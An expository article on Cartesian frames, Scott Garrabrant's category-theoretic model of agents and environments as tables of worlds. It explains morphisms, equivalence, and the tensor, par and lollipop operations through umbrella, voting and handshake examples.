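# Tensor and Par Products of Cartesian Frames

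## Cartesian frames: agents, environments and the maps between them

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical model of an agent facing an environment. It is a table in which each row is an option of the agent, each column is an option of the environment, and each cell is the possible world that results from that pair of options. The tensor product (⊗) combines two frames into one whose agent is a team of the two agents, and par (⅋) combines them into one whose environment is a team of the two environments. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the model in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum in October and November 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers as a way to study the acts open to an agent before asking which is best.

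Most formal models of agency fix the boundary between agent and world in advance. In reinforcement learning, for instance, only actions and observations cross it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, is a model of this kind. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program could approximate from below, and does as well as possible on average over them. Real agents, however, are part of the world they act in. This situation, called embedded agency, causes problems for models with a fixed boundary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one such problem for AIXI. If the environment contains a second AIXI, no program can approximate that environment in the required way, so the first AIXI does not consider the true environment.

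One can draw the line between agent and environment in different places. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, illustrated this with a sports team. The team can be the agent, with the field and the opponents as its environment, or a single player can be the agent, with the teammates as part of the environment too. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that agency is always relative to a reference frame, but it does not define reference frames mathematically. Garrabrant's frames are different from those reference frames, but they supply some mathematics for the sports-team problem, because one can define several of them on the same set of worlds and compare them. The opening post of the series, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, keeps the split between agent and environment and treats it as one of many ways to divide up the world.

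### The table and what an agent can control

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that assigns a world a·e in W to each pair (a, e). It resembles the payoff table of a game, with worlds in the cells instead of payoffs. In the slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant lists game theory among the idea's influences, along with Hutter's agent model and Judea Pearl's work on causality.

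The standard example is an agent who takes an umbrella (u) or does not (n), while the weather brings rain (r) or sun (s):

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

Here W has four members, and ur is the world with an umbrella and rain. A world can be a whole history, and an option can be a whole policy instead of a single movement. Garrabrant avoids the word "actions" for the members of A and describes them as "possible ways the agent can choose to be". The definition doesn't include time, inputs or outputs, which the theory is meant to recover from patterns in the table.

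The counterpart of an output is a set of worlds that the agent can bring about. An agent *ensures* a set S if some row lies wholly inside S, *prevents* S if some row lies wholly outside it, and *controls* S if both hold. If S = {ur, us}, the worlds with an umbrella, then row u lies inside S and row n lies outside, so the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. The agent can neither ensure nor prevent {ur, nr}, "it rains", because each row has one world in the set and one outside it. The agent can ensure {ur, us, nr}, "umbrella or rain", by choosing u, but cannot prevent it, because row n contains nr. Of the sixteen subsets of W, the agent ensures seven and prevents seven, but controls only {ur, us} and its complement {nr, ns}.

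An agent controls a set of worlds only if it can both ensure and prevent it. If we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, every cell of that column holds the same world m. Any set the agent can ensure must then contain m, and any set it can prevent must exclude m, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure "umbrella or meteor".

Swapping the two sides of a frame gives its dual, C*, whose agent options are E and whose environment options are A. This transposes the table. In the dual of the umbrella frame, the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains. The definition allows this because it treats the two sides alike. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second post in Garrabrant's series, offers a more natural reading, in which the columns represent the agent's uncertainty. The dual then swaps choice and uncertainty, so "What will I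 do?" becomes "What game am I playing?" Taking the dual twice returns the original frame.

### Morphisms

Let D = (B, F, ⋆) be a second frame over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of maps, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

The agent map g goes from C to D, and the environment map h goes from D to C. Garrabrant reads the pair as an interface through which the agent of C can play the game of D. The agent of C picks a, which g translates into an option for D's agent. The environment of D picks f, which h translates into a column of C. Each table then gives a resulting world, and the equation requires the two worlds to be the same.

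Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing a road. The worlds are numbers that measure how much she likes each outcome. She knows two roads at first, then discovers a third through the countryside.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let C be the frame with the top two rows and D the frame with all three. Let g send each road to itself and h send each kind of weather to itself. For the seaside road in rain, the left side of the equation is seaside·h(rain) = seaside·rain = 1, and the right side is g(seaside)⋆rain = 1. The other two seaside cells give 5 = 5 and 7 = 7, and the three highway cells each give 5 = 5. All six equations hold, so (g, h) is a morphism from C to D. There is no morphism from D to C, because it would have to send the country road to one of C's two roads, and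 the equation would then require a 6 in C's table, which has none.

The driver with three roads has more options, and in general a morphism from C to D is evidence that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Part of this is easy to prove. If row a of C lies inside S, then g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) is in S for every f, so row g(a) of D also lies inside S. Hence D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can, and the same argument works for preventing and controlling.

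"Stronger" is ambiguous, though, because an agent can gain either from having more options or from facing fewer environments. Garrabrant's example is a handshake. Two parties can each offer a hand or not; if both offer, the result is world y, and otherwise it is world x. Compare this two-by-two frame with the frame whose single cell is x. There is a morphism from the small frame to the large one because the large frame's agent can guarantee x by refusing to shake. There is also a morphism from the large frame to the small one because the small frame amounts to the large one plus a promise that the environment will refuse. Each agent is therefore at least as strong as the other, in different senses, even though the frames are different.

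Two large frames filled in at random usually have no morphisms between them, and Garrabrant conjectured that deciding whether a morphism exists between two given frames is NP-complete. The columns of a tensor product are morphisms, so a tensor product can have few columns or none.

### When two frames are the same

Two frames are isomorphic (≅) if one becomes the other by relabelling rows and columns, or, in terms of maps, if there is a morphism between them in which g and h are both one-to-one correspondences. For many purposes this is too strict. Suppose the umbrella table had separate rows for carrying the umbrella in the left hand and in the right, while the worlds recorded only whether there was an umbrella:

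| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **left hand** | ur | us |
| **right hand** | ur | us |
| **none** | nr | ns |

The top two rows are identical, so choosing between them doesn't affect which world results. Deleting one gives back the original table. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent (≃) if removing duplicate rows and columns from both leaves isomorphic tables. Almost everywhere in the theory, equivalent frames are treated as the same, so differences between worlds matter more than the labels of options.

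Duplicates arise naturally when one moves to a coarse world model, a set of worlds that leaves out detail. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent who may ask for chocolate or not, in four situations: there are only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds are orange, apple and chocolate, all four columns differ. A coarser model uses a function that maps each snack to how much the agent enjoys it, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. Because this function doesn't distinguish oranges from apples, the two columns without chocolate become identical, as do the two with it, and merging the duplicates leaves two columns.

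C ≃ D exactly when there are morphisms in both directions such that composing them in either order sends every row to a duplicate of itself. The handshake frame is not equivalent to the one-cell frame, because mapping to the one-cell frame and back sends its two rows to the same row, and the two are not duplicates.

### Four small frames, and two ways to combine agents

Four very small frames play the part that 0 and 1 play in arithmetic. Assume that W has at least one world.

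| Frame | Agent options | Environment options | Sets the agent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | one | every world in W | none |
| **⊥** | every world in W | one | all except the empty set and W |
| **0** | none | one | none |
| **⊤** | one | none | all, vacuously |

In 1, the environment alone determines the world, while in ⊥ the agent chooses it. Transposing 1 gives ⊥, and transposing 0 gives ⊤. The last entry in the table is an artefact of having no columns, because the statement "every cell in this row lies in S" is then true for any S, even the empty set. This case will matter because some tensor products have no columns.

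There is exactly one morphism from C to ⊥ for each column of C, because such a morphism sends ⊥'s only column to some column e of C, and the equation then forces g(a) = a·e. By the same reasoning, there is exactly one morphism from 1 to C for each row of C.

The sum C ⊕ D represents an agent that can choose which of two agents to be. It picks an option from A or from B, and each column is a pair (e, f) that specifies how the environment responds in either case. In Garrabrant's example, one agent is Rebecca playing chess and the other is Rebecca eating lunch, who would put her plate on the chessboard. Their sum is a Rebecca who can choose between the game and lunch.

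In the product C & D, the environment chooses which of the two frames the agent faces. Each column therefore comes from E or from F, and each row is a pair (a, b), where the agent uses a if the frame is C and b if it is D. For example, the product of a rain-only umbrella frame and a sun-only one has four rows (always take it, never take it, take it only in rain, take it only in sun), so it describes an agent who sees the weather before deciding.

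Neither operation lets two agents' choices take effect together. The tensor product does.

### Where the mathematics comes from and what the model assumes

Mathematicians studied this object, under the name Chu space, long before anyone used it to model agents. A Chu space is a table with entries from a fixed set, and its morphisms are the ones above. In *The Chu Construction*, Michael Barr recounts that in 1975 he began studying categories (systems of objects and maps) that look the same when all the maps are reversed, and in which the maps between two objects themselves form an object. His examples were few and hard to build. Then he noticed that textbooks on vector spaces used pairs of spaces with a function that combines a member of each, a device he later traced to a 1945 paper by George Mackey. Barr guessed half of the formula for a tensor product of such pairs and worked out the rest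 by requiring it to fit the other operations he wanted. He left the "unpleasant details" to his student Po-Hsiang Chu, whose 1978 master's thesis became an appendix to Barr's 1979 book.

Much of the algebra of Cartesian frames predates the frames themselves, and Garrabrant says the same about the early posts. The new part is interpreting rows as an agent's choices, along with the questions this raises, such as when one agent is part of another.

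That reading assumes free choice. Every row is open to the agent, and the model does not describe how the agent picks one. A complete physical description of a deterministic machine would leave it only one row, so frames do not apply directly to physics at that level. Shah's summary describes them as a model of agency from the inside. Frames also do not help identify agents. Shah builds a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the definition allows it.

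Cartesian frames also lack probabilities and utilities. The umbrella table does not record how likely rain is or whether the agent minds getting wet, so it cannot be used to decide which row to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues leave a probability measure over environments to later work. They expect utilities to be easier to add, since the chocolate example already includes levels of enjoyment. Without probabilities, ensuring is a worst-case notion in which a freak event counts as much as ordinary weather. Wrongly including a single column can therefore make it seem that the agent cannot ensure something it really can.

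## The tensor product: two agents as one team

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post in Garrabrant's series, explains the tensor with an example of a mining robot, a drilling robot, and an AI supervisor that can override either one. In the sum C ⊕ D and the product C & D, both from *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the supervisor controls only one robot while the other runs on its own. In the tensor C ⊗ D, the supervisor controls both robots at once and can make them work together.

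### The definition

Let Alice be the agent of C = (A, E, ·) and Bob the agent of D = (B, F, ⋆). Their tensor product is

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D*), ⋄), where (a, b) ⋄ (g, h) = b⋆g(a) = a·h(b).

The rows of the tensor product are the elements of A × B, the pairs of an option for Alice and an option for Bob. If she has three options and he has four, the team has twelve. The group's options therefore differ from those of its members. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with social choice theory, in which individuals and the group all have preferences over the same alternatives. The team can choose any pair, which amounts to assuming perfect coordination. Frames contain no preferences, so the tensor describes what Alice and Bob could do together, but not whether they would agree to do it.

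A column of Alice's table settles everything that Alice does not, including what Bob does. The team chooses for Bob, so an environment for the team must leave his choice open and settle the rest. Adding Bob's choice should then give a complete environment for Alice, which defines a function h from B to E. Likewise, adding Alice's choice to the same environment must give a complete environment for Bob, which defines a function g from A to F.

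Suppose Alice picks a and Bob picks b. Alice's table gives the world a·h(b), and Bob's gives b⋆g(a). Both describe what happens when the team plays (a, b), so they must be the same world for every a and b. This is exactly the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from C to the dual D*, because in D* the agent's options are F and the environment's are B. So the columns of the team's table are the members of hom(C, D*).

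A column of the tensor can be pictured as a completed crossword. The grid has a row for each of Alice's options and a column for each of Bob's, and each square contains the resulting world. Bob's choice is fixed along each down word, so the word must match a column of Alice's table. Alice's choice is fixed along each across word, so the word must match a column of Bob's. The team's environments are the ways to fill the grid. (If either table has duplicate columns, several morphisms can give the same grid, and these are duplicate columns in the tensor.) Every square belongs to two words, so there may be few solutions or none.

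### Three voters

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* works through an example in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote at the same time on whether to have a party. A world records who voted for the party, so there are eight worlds: ε (nobody), J, K, L, JK, JL, KL and JKL. Jack's frame has a row for each way he can vote and a column for each way the other two can vote. The column headings list which of the others vote for the party.

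| | none | K | L | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack for** | J | JK | JL | JKL |
| **Jack against** | ε | K | L | KL |

Kate's frame has the same form:

| | none | J | L | JL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kate for** | K | JK | KL | JKL |
| **Kate against** | ε | J | L | JL |

To find the columns of Jack ⊗ Kate, we need a function g that assigns one of Kate's columns to each of Jack's votes, and a function h that assigns one of Jack's columns to each of Kate's votes. There are 4² = 16 candidates for each function, so there are 256 candidate pairs.

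Most of them fail because they don't match Jack's or Kate's own vote. When Jack votes for the party, every world in his row contains J. The worlds from Kate's table must match, so g(Jack for) must be column J or JL. When he votes against, no world in his row contains J, so g(Jack against) must be "none" or L. The same reasoning limits h(Kate for) to K or KL, and h(Kate against) to "none" or L.

This leaves two possibilities for each of four values, or sixteen pairs, and the only open question in each case is whether the column includes Luke's vote. The equation a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) requires L to appear in h(b) exactly when it appears in g(a), whichever votes a and b we choose. So all four columns must include Luke or all four must omit him. Two pairs survive:

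| | g(Jack for) | g(Jack against) | h(Kate for) | h(Kate against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Luke against** | J | none | K | none |
| **Luke for** | JL | L | KL | L |

Both satisfy the equation for all four combinations of votes. For instance, let Jack vote for the party and Kate against, and take the second pair. Jack's table gives the world in row "for" and column L, which is JL. Kate's table gives the world in row "against" and column JL, which is also JL. The tensor product is therefore a table of four rows and two columns:

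| Jack ⊗ Kate | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| **both for** | JK | JKL |
| **only Jack for** | J | JL |
| **only Kate for** | K | KL |
| **neither for** | ε | L |

Luke's frame has two rows for his vote and four columns for the votes of Jack and Kate. Transposing it gives this table, up to the order and labels of the rows and columns, so Jack ⊗ Kate ≅ Luke*, as we would hope, since Jack and Kate are Luke's whole environment. The calculation recovers Luke's vote from Jack's and Kate's tables alone, as the one thing that neither of them decides. This result depends on worlds that record every vote. If they recorded only whether the party took place, the tensor would also contain spurious environments, which the two tables permit but the voting rule does not.

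The team controls many more sets of worlds than either member does. Jack's two rows divide the eight worlds into halves, so he controls only the sets "Jack votes for" and "Jack votes against". The team's four rows divide the worlds into pairs, and it controls every set that contains at least one whole pair and excludes at least one whole pair. That is 110 of the 256 sets, including the set of worlds in which a majority votes for the party. Jack and Kate can ensure a majority by both voting for the party and prevent one by both voting against it, but neither can ensure or prevent it alone.

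### The laws of the tensor

The tensor obeys several laws one would expect of a product, including commutativity, C ⊗ D ≅ D ⊗ C. Swapping the members turns each row (a, b) into (b, a) and each column (g, h) into (h, g), and the equation between the two worlds stays the same. In the crossword picture, this reflects the grid so that across words become down words.

The frame 1, which has one row and a column for every world, is the identity for the tensor product: C ⊗ 1 ≅ C. Adding this powerless agent to a team therefore changes nothing. The new teammate has a single option, b, so the team has one row for each row of C. The columns are the morphisms from C to 1*, which is ⊥, and there is one of these for each column of C. Matching entries are equal because the world in row (a, b) and column (g, h) is a·h(b).

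The agent in 0 has no options, so there are no pairs (a, b) and C ⊗ 0 has no rows. It has one column, because there is exactly one morphism from C to 0* = ⊤. Thus C ⊗ 0 ≅ 0, just as multiplying a number by zero gives zero.

Associativity means that the order in which three agents form a team does not matter. Let the frames be C₀, C₁ and C₂, with agent options A₀, A₁ and A₂ and environment options E₀, E₁ and E₂. For the three together, an environment should produce a complete environment for any one member from the choices of the other two. It is therefore a triple of functions

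- g₀ from A₁ × A₂ to E₀,
- g₁ from A₀ × A₂ to E₁,
- g₂ from A₀ × A₁ to E₂,

such that a₀·g₀(a₁, a₂) = a₁·g₁(a₀, a₂) = a₂·g₂(a₀, a₁) for all choices of the three members. (The dot stands for whichever table the option belongs to.)

To see that (C₀ ⊗ C₁) ⊗ C₂ has these environments, consider one of its columns. By definition, it is a morphism from C₀ ⊗ C₁ to C₂*, which consists of a function g₂ from A₀ × A₁ to E₂ and a function that assigns a column of C₀ ⊗ C₁ to each a₂. Each assigned column is a pair of functions, one from A₀ to E₁ and one from A₁ to E₀. If we let a₂ vary, these become g₁ and g₀. The condition on the inner pair makes the first two worlds in the chain equal, and the condition on the outer pair makes them equal to the third. Reversing these steps recovers the column from the triple. The definition of the triples is symmetric in the three agents, so grouping C₁ with C₂ first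 gives the same frame.

For the three voters there is only one such triple, because the columns have to agree with all three votes and the votes determine the world. Jack ⊗ Kate ⊗ Luke therefore has eight rows, one for each world, and a single column, so it is ⊥, the frame of an agent that chooses the world.

The tensor also respects biextensional equivalence, meaning that if C ≃ C′ and D ≃ D′, then C ⊗ D ≃ C′ ⊗ D′. Because the tensor is commutative, it is enough to show this when only C is replaced. Equivalence gives morphisms from C to C′ and back whose round trips send each row to a duplicate of itself. Applying their agent maps to a in each pair (a, b), with b fixed, maps the rows of C ⊗ D to those of C′ ⊗ D and back. The columns also carry over, because composing a morphism from C′ to D* with the one from C to C′ gives a morphism from C to D*. A round trip sends (a, b) to (a′, b), where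 a′ is a duplicate of a. These rows are duplicates in the tensor, since a′·h(b) = a·h(b) for every column.

The last law is that the tensor distributes over the sum: (C₀ ⊕ C₁) ⊗ D ≅ (C₀ ⊗ D) ⊕ (C₁ ⊗ D). In the earlier example, Rebecca can choose between playing chess and eating lunch. Teaming her with Bob gives the same frame as a choice between two teams, chess-playing Rebecca with Bob and lunching Rebecca with Bob. The agent's options match because any option of Rebecca's, from chess or from lunch, paired with an option of Bob's is an option for one of the two teams. The environment's options match because a morphism from C₀ ⊕ C₁ to D* amounts to a morphism from C₀ to D* together with one from C₁ to D*, and these pairs are the columns of the sum on the right. Together with the dual, these laws form part of the structure called a star-autonomous category.

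### What a team inherits from its members

If Bob has at least one option, the team can ensure anything that Alice can, because it can copy Alice while Bob does something arbitrary. For any option b of Bob's, one map sends each of Alice's options a to the team's option (a, b), and another sends each of the team's environments (g, h) to Alice's environment h(b). These maps form a morphism from C to C ⊗ D, since the team's entry (a, b) ⋄ (g, h) equals Alice's entry a·h(b). A morphism carries over everything an agent can ensure, prevent or control.

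In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) expresses the final step entirely in terms of morphisms. Let 1_S be the frame with one row whose columns are the worlds in S. An agent can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to its frame. If Alice can ensure S, composing the morphism from 1_S to C with the one from C to C ⊗ D gives a morphism from 1_S to the team's frame, so the team can ensure S too.

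Members can also combine their guarantees. Suppose that option a ensures S for Alice and option b ensures T for Bob. Every entry in the row (a, b) equals a·h(b), which is in S, and also equals b⋆g(a), which is in T, so the team can ensure that both hold. For example, if Alice can lock one of a building's doors and Bob can lock another, the team can lock both. The case where S and T cannot both hold is more interesting.

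### Agents that overlap

Suppose that Alice can ensure S and Bob can prevent it. Then there is an a with a·e in S for every e, and a b with b⋆f outside S for every f. A column (g, h) of the tensor would have to satisfy a·h(b) = b⋆g(a), but the left side is in S and the right side is not, so the tensor has no columns. It has at least one row, (a, b), and rows without cells are all duplicates. Deleting the duplicates leaves one row and no columns, so C ⊗ D ≃ ⊤.

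An agent that controls S can both ensure and prevent it, so we can use two copies of the same agent, one to ensure S and the other to prevent it. So C ⊗ C ≃ ⊤ for any frame C whose agent controls something. In the umbrella example, one copy of the agent could take the umbrella while the other left it at home, and no world fits both choices. The tensor of this frame with itself has four rows and no columns.

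The same thing happens when two agents merely share a part. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a corporation whose sales department includes a personal assistant. If the assistant controls whether a memo goes out, then so do the sales department and the corporation, by the inheritance argument above. The tensor of the department and the corporation is therefore ⊤, because it would let someone decide for the assistant twice, in contradictory ways. This is why *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* recommends the tensor only for agents that do not overlap.

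A tensor can collapse even when neither agent controls anything. In the handshake frame, the world is y if both parties offer a hand and x otherwise. A second frame is the same except that x and y are swapped. The agent of the first frame can guarantee x by refusing, and the agent of the second can guarantee y the same way, so their tensor is ⊤. In a comment on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Ramana Kumar used these two frames as a counterexample to Garrabrant's claim that a sum of two frames controls only what one or the other controls. Neither agent controls {x}, but an agent who can choose which of them to be does. Garrabrant deleted the claim and called the episode "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs".

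An agent never conflicts with its own environment in this way. If row a were entirely inside S and column e entirely outside it, the world a·e where they meet would be both in S and not in S. C ⊗ C* always has a column, because its columns are the morphisms from C to itself, and the identity is one of them. In the umbrella example the identity is the only column, so the person and the weather together determine the world.

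Although conflicting guarantees always empty the tensor, an empty tensor does not always come from conflicting guarantees. Consider these two frames over the worlds x, y and z:

| Alice | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | x | y | z |
| **a₂** | y | z | x |

| Bob | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | x | y |
| **b₂** | y | x |

Alice can ensure only the set of all three worlds. Bob can prevent only {z} and the empty set, so Alice can ensure no set that Bob can prevent. But their crossword still has no solution. If Alice plays a₁, Bob's two options must lead to x and y in some order, so h must use Alice's columns e₁ and e₂. If she plays a₂ instead, those columns give y and z, but z does not appear in Bob's table. The two frames fail to describe a common situation, even though nobody is playing two parts at once.

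A tensor with columns also does not show that the agents are distinct. The tensor of the handshake frame with itself has two columns. In one, the world is y if both agents offer and x otherwise; in the other, it is always x. Three of the four rows are therefore identical, and deleting the duplicates gives back the handshake frame. If the two agents are really one person, the option "offer and refuse" makes no sense. But that option leads to x, just as refusing does, so the table contains no contradiction, and we cannot tell from the frames alone whether they describe one person or two.

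## Par and lollipop: combining environments and leaving gaps in agents

Par does to environments what the tensor does to agents. To compute C ⅋ D, one transposes both tables, takes their tensor product and transposes the result, which is why *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes it as a tensor of the environments. With Alice again as the agent of C = (A, E, ·) and Bob as the agent of D = (B, F, ⋆), the definition is

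C ⅋ D = (hom(C*, D), E × F, ⋄).

The entry in row (g, h) and column (e, f) is the world h(f)·e, which equals g(e)⋆f because (g, h) is a morphism.

The two descriptions agree. The agent options of C* are E and those of D* are F, so C* ⊗ D* has a row for each pair (e, f). Its columns are the morphisms from C* to the dual of D*, which is D. Transposing this table makes the morphisms the rows and the pairs the columns, so C ⅋ D = (C* ⊗ D*)*.

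Each option for the environment of C ⅋ D consists of a column e for Alice and a column f for Bob. Each option for the combined agent is a pair of policies, h and g, where h determines Alice's option from Bob's column and g determines Bob's option from Alice's column. For every e and f, the world h(f)·e in Alice's table must equal the world g(e)⋆f in Bob's.

The laws of par follow from those of the tensor by transposing. Par is commutative and associative, and it respects biextensional equivalence. Its identity is ⊥, the frame of an agent that chooses the world, because C ⅋ ⊥ = (C* ⊗ 1)* ≅ (C*)* = C. Since & is the dual of ⊕, par distributes over &:

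(C₀ & C₁) ⅋ D ≅ (C₀ ⅋ D) & (C₁ ⅋ D).

Transposing also reverses the inheritance result for teams. A team can ensure whatever either member can. For C ⅋ D, if Alice's and Bob's tables each have at least one column, then anything the agent can ensure, Alice and Bob can each ensure too. To see this for Alice, fix any column f of Bob's. The maps sending each option (g, h) to h(f) and each of Alice's columns e to (e, f) form a morphism from C ⅋ D to C.

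### Why par is usually trivial

Suppose that one of Alice's columns, e, lies wholly inside a set S of worlds and one of Bob's, f, lies wholly outside it. Then the agent of C* can ensure S and the agent of D* can prevent it. Because these guarantees conflict, C* ⊗ D* has no columns. Its transpose, C ⅋ D, therefore has no options, so C ⅋ D ≃ 0.

The par of two frames has no rows whenever a fact that could go either way is settled outside both agents. In the vote on the party, Luke's vote is such a fact for Jack and Kate. The environment of Jack ⅋ Kate can pair the column of Jack's table in which Luke votes for the party and Kate doesn't with the column of Kate's table in which neither Jack nor Luke does. Luke votes for the party in every world in Jack's column and in no world in Kate's, so no reply leads to the same world in both tables. Jack ⅋ Kate therefore has sixteen columns and no rows.

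The tensor has the corresponding restriction that its agents must not overlap, but this is easier to satisfy. Garrabrant notes that simple examples tend to have small agents in a large environment, so disjoint agents are easy to find. For par, the two agents must together cover everything that could vary, and examples of that are much harder to find. He considers par much harder to interpret than the tensor, did not expect to use it often, and included it for completeness.

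### Two cases that can be read

The voting example does contain agents large enough for par. Since Jack ⊗ Kate ≅ Luke*, the same calculation for the other pairs gives Kate ⊗ Luke ≅ Jack* and Jack ⊗ Luke ≅ Kate*. Hence

(Kate ⊗ Luke) ⅋ (Jack ⊗ Luke) ≅ Jack* ⅋ Kate* = (Jack ⊗ Kate)* ≅ Luke.

The par of the two teams is the member they share. We can also see this from the policies. The environment supplies Jack's vote to the team of Kate and Luke, and Kate's vote to the team of Jack and Luke. For the worlds to match, the second team must have Jack vote as the environment has specified for the first, and the first team must do likewise with Kate. Luke belongs to both teams. One team's policy sets his vote according to Kate's vote and the other's according to Jack's. These can agree in all four cases only if his vote is constant, so two options remain:

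| | both for | only Jack for | only Kate for | neither for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Luke for** | JKL | JL | KL | L |
| **Luke against** | JK | J | K | ε |

The second case removes Luke, so Jack and Kate are the only voters and there are four worlds. Jack and Kate are then each other's whole environment. Their tensor has four rows, one for each world, and a single column, so it is ⊥. This means the two voters together fully control the world. Their par is 1, the transpose of Kate ⊗ Jack, so its agent has a single option and no control over the world.

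The same pattern holds for any number of voters if the worlds record every vote. If two groups have no member in common, the tensor of their frames is the frame of everyone in either group. If every voter is in at least one of the groups, the par of their frames is the frame of the voters in both. Otherwise, the par is equivalent to 0. When Jack and Kate are the only voters, each is a group of one and nobody is in both groups, so the par of their frames is the frame of nobody, which is 1.

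### Does par model opponents?

The tensor models a team, but par behaves more like an overlap between two agents than a contest between them. The voting pattern suggests this, as does the fact that par's agent can ensure only what both agents can ensure. If Jack wants the party and Kate does not, they are opponents, but with two voters their par's agent has no choice to make, and with three voters it has no options at all. Jack's own frame already represents the contest, because Kate's votes are among its columns.

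This reading comes from the voting examples, in which each person makes a separate choice and the worlds record all of them. It is less helpful elsewhere. For example, the par and the tensor of the handshake frame with itself are both equivalent to the original frame, so par does not identify an overlap that differs from the team.

The guess may come from linear logic, which uses the same symbols. Logicians often interpret linear logic through games. *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic* (Abramsky and Jagadeesan, 2013) treats a formula as a game between Player and Opponent, a proof as a winning strategy for Player, and negation as swapping the two roles. Both tensor and par put two games side by side. In the tensor, only Opponent may switch between games, so Player must reply in the game where Opponent has just moved. In par, only Player may switch, so Player can use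 what happens in one game to decide what to do in the other.

One illustration of par is someone who plays Karpov and Kasparov at once, white on one board and black on the other, with a screen between the champions. By copying each champion's moves onto the other board, the player effectively makes them play each other. The agent of C ⅋ C* can use a similar strategy. The environment supplies a column e of C and a column of C*, which is one of Alice's options a. The agent can then play a in C and e in C*, and both tables give a·e. This strategy is always available, so the agent of C ⅋ C* always has at least one option.

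Every operation in these games involves an opponent, not only par. Abramsky and Jagadeesan match Player with a system and Opponent with its environment throughout. *Semantics of Interaction* (2013) gives the example of Tom, Tim and Tony talking in a room. Tom sees himself as the system and the other two as the environment, while Tim sees Tom as part of the environment. The games in that work always have an Opponent, even though they model a fragment of linear logic without par.

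The comparison is also limited, because the two chess games can end differently, whereas both tables in C ⅋ D must give the same world. This requirement is why par is so often empty. Another difference is that tensor and par have the same identity in Abramsky and Jagadeesan's games, which makes tensor a special case of par. For frames, the identity is 1 for tensor and ⊥ for par, the opposite extremes that the two-voter example produced.

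### Lollipop

The third operation, lollipop, combines the agent of one frame with the environment of the other:

C ⊸ D = (hom(C, D), A × F, ⋄), where (g, h) ⋄ (a, f) = g(a)⋆f = a·h(f).

Replacing C by C* in the definition of par gives the table of C ⊸ D, so C ⊸ D ≅ C* ⅋ D ≅ (C ⊗ D*)*. Garrabrant reads C ⊸ D as "D with a C-shaped hole in it". His example is a football team with one player removed. The rest of the team needs the missing player and the kind of environment a football team faces, so a column is a pair (a, f). A row is a morphism from C to D, which is a way for the agent of C to fill the role of D's agent.

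The voters provide a case we can check. The team of Jack and Kate with a Jack-shaped hole should be Kate, and it is:

Jack ⊸ (Jack ⊗ Kate) ≅ Jack ⊸ Luke* ≅ (Jack ⊗ Luke)* ≅ Kate.

The two rows are the two ways to fit Jack into the team, one with Kate voting for the party and one with her voting against it. A Luke-shaped hole in the same team is (Luke ⊗ Luke)*. Luke controls his own vote, so Luke ⊗ Luke ≃ ⊤ and (Luke ⊗ Luke)* ≃ 0, which means there is no way to fit Luke into a team whose environment is Luke himself.

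Two identities connect lollipop to the small frames. The first, 1 ⊸ C ≅ C, means that leaving a hole for a powerless agent changes nothing. The second is C ⊸ ⊥ ≅ C*. The agent of ⊥ decides everything, so taking out the part that Alice decides leaves her environment. This second identity could serve as the definition of the dual.

Lollipop is also related to the tensor, because morphisms from C ⊗ D to a third frame G correspond one to one with morphisms from D to C ⊸ G. Alice and Bob can fill a role together in as many ways as Bob can fill what remains of it once we leave a place for Alice. nLab's *Chu construction*, a category theory wiki page, calls this correspondence the main thing to check and leaves it as an exercise. It follows from associativity. The morphisms from C ⊗ D to G are the columns of (C ⊗ D) ⊗ G*. The morphisms from D to C ⊸ G, which is (C ⊗ G*)*, are the columns of D ⊗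 (C ⊗ G*). The two products have the same three factors, so their columns correspond.

### Assuming and committing

Tensor and lollipop also express two common ways to shrink a table. Both use 1_S, the one-row frame whose columns are the worlds in S. Garrabrant describes its agent as one that is powerless but has been promised that S will happen.

The tensor 1_S ⊗ C has the same rows as C, since the agent of 1_S has only one option. Its columns are the morphisms from 1_S to C*. Such a morphism picks a column e of C and matches each world a·e with a world in S, which is possible only if the whole column lies inside S. So 1_S ⊗ C is C with only the columns that lie entirely inside S. Garrabrant calls this *assuming* S.

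The rows of 1_S ⊸ C are the morphisms from 1_S to C. By the same argument, there is one for each row of C that lies entirely inside S, and the columns are unchanged. This operation is called *committing* to S.

In the umbrella frame, let S = {ur, us, nr}, "umbrella or rain". If we assume S, we delete the sunny column because it contains ns, which is not in S. This leaves an agent who can choose whether to take the umbrella, in an environment where it always rains. If we commit to S, we delete the row without the umbrella, which also contains ns. This leaves an agent who takes the umbrella whatever the weather.

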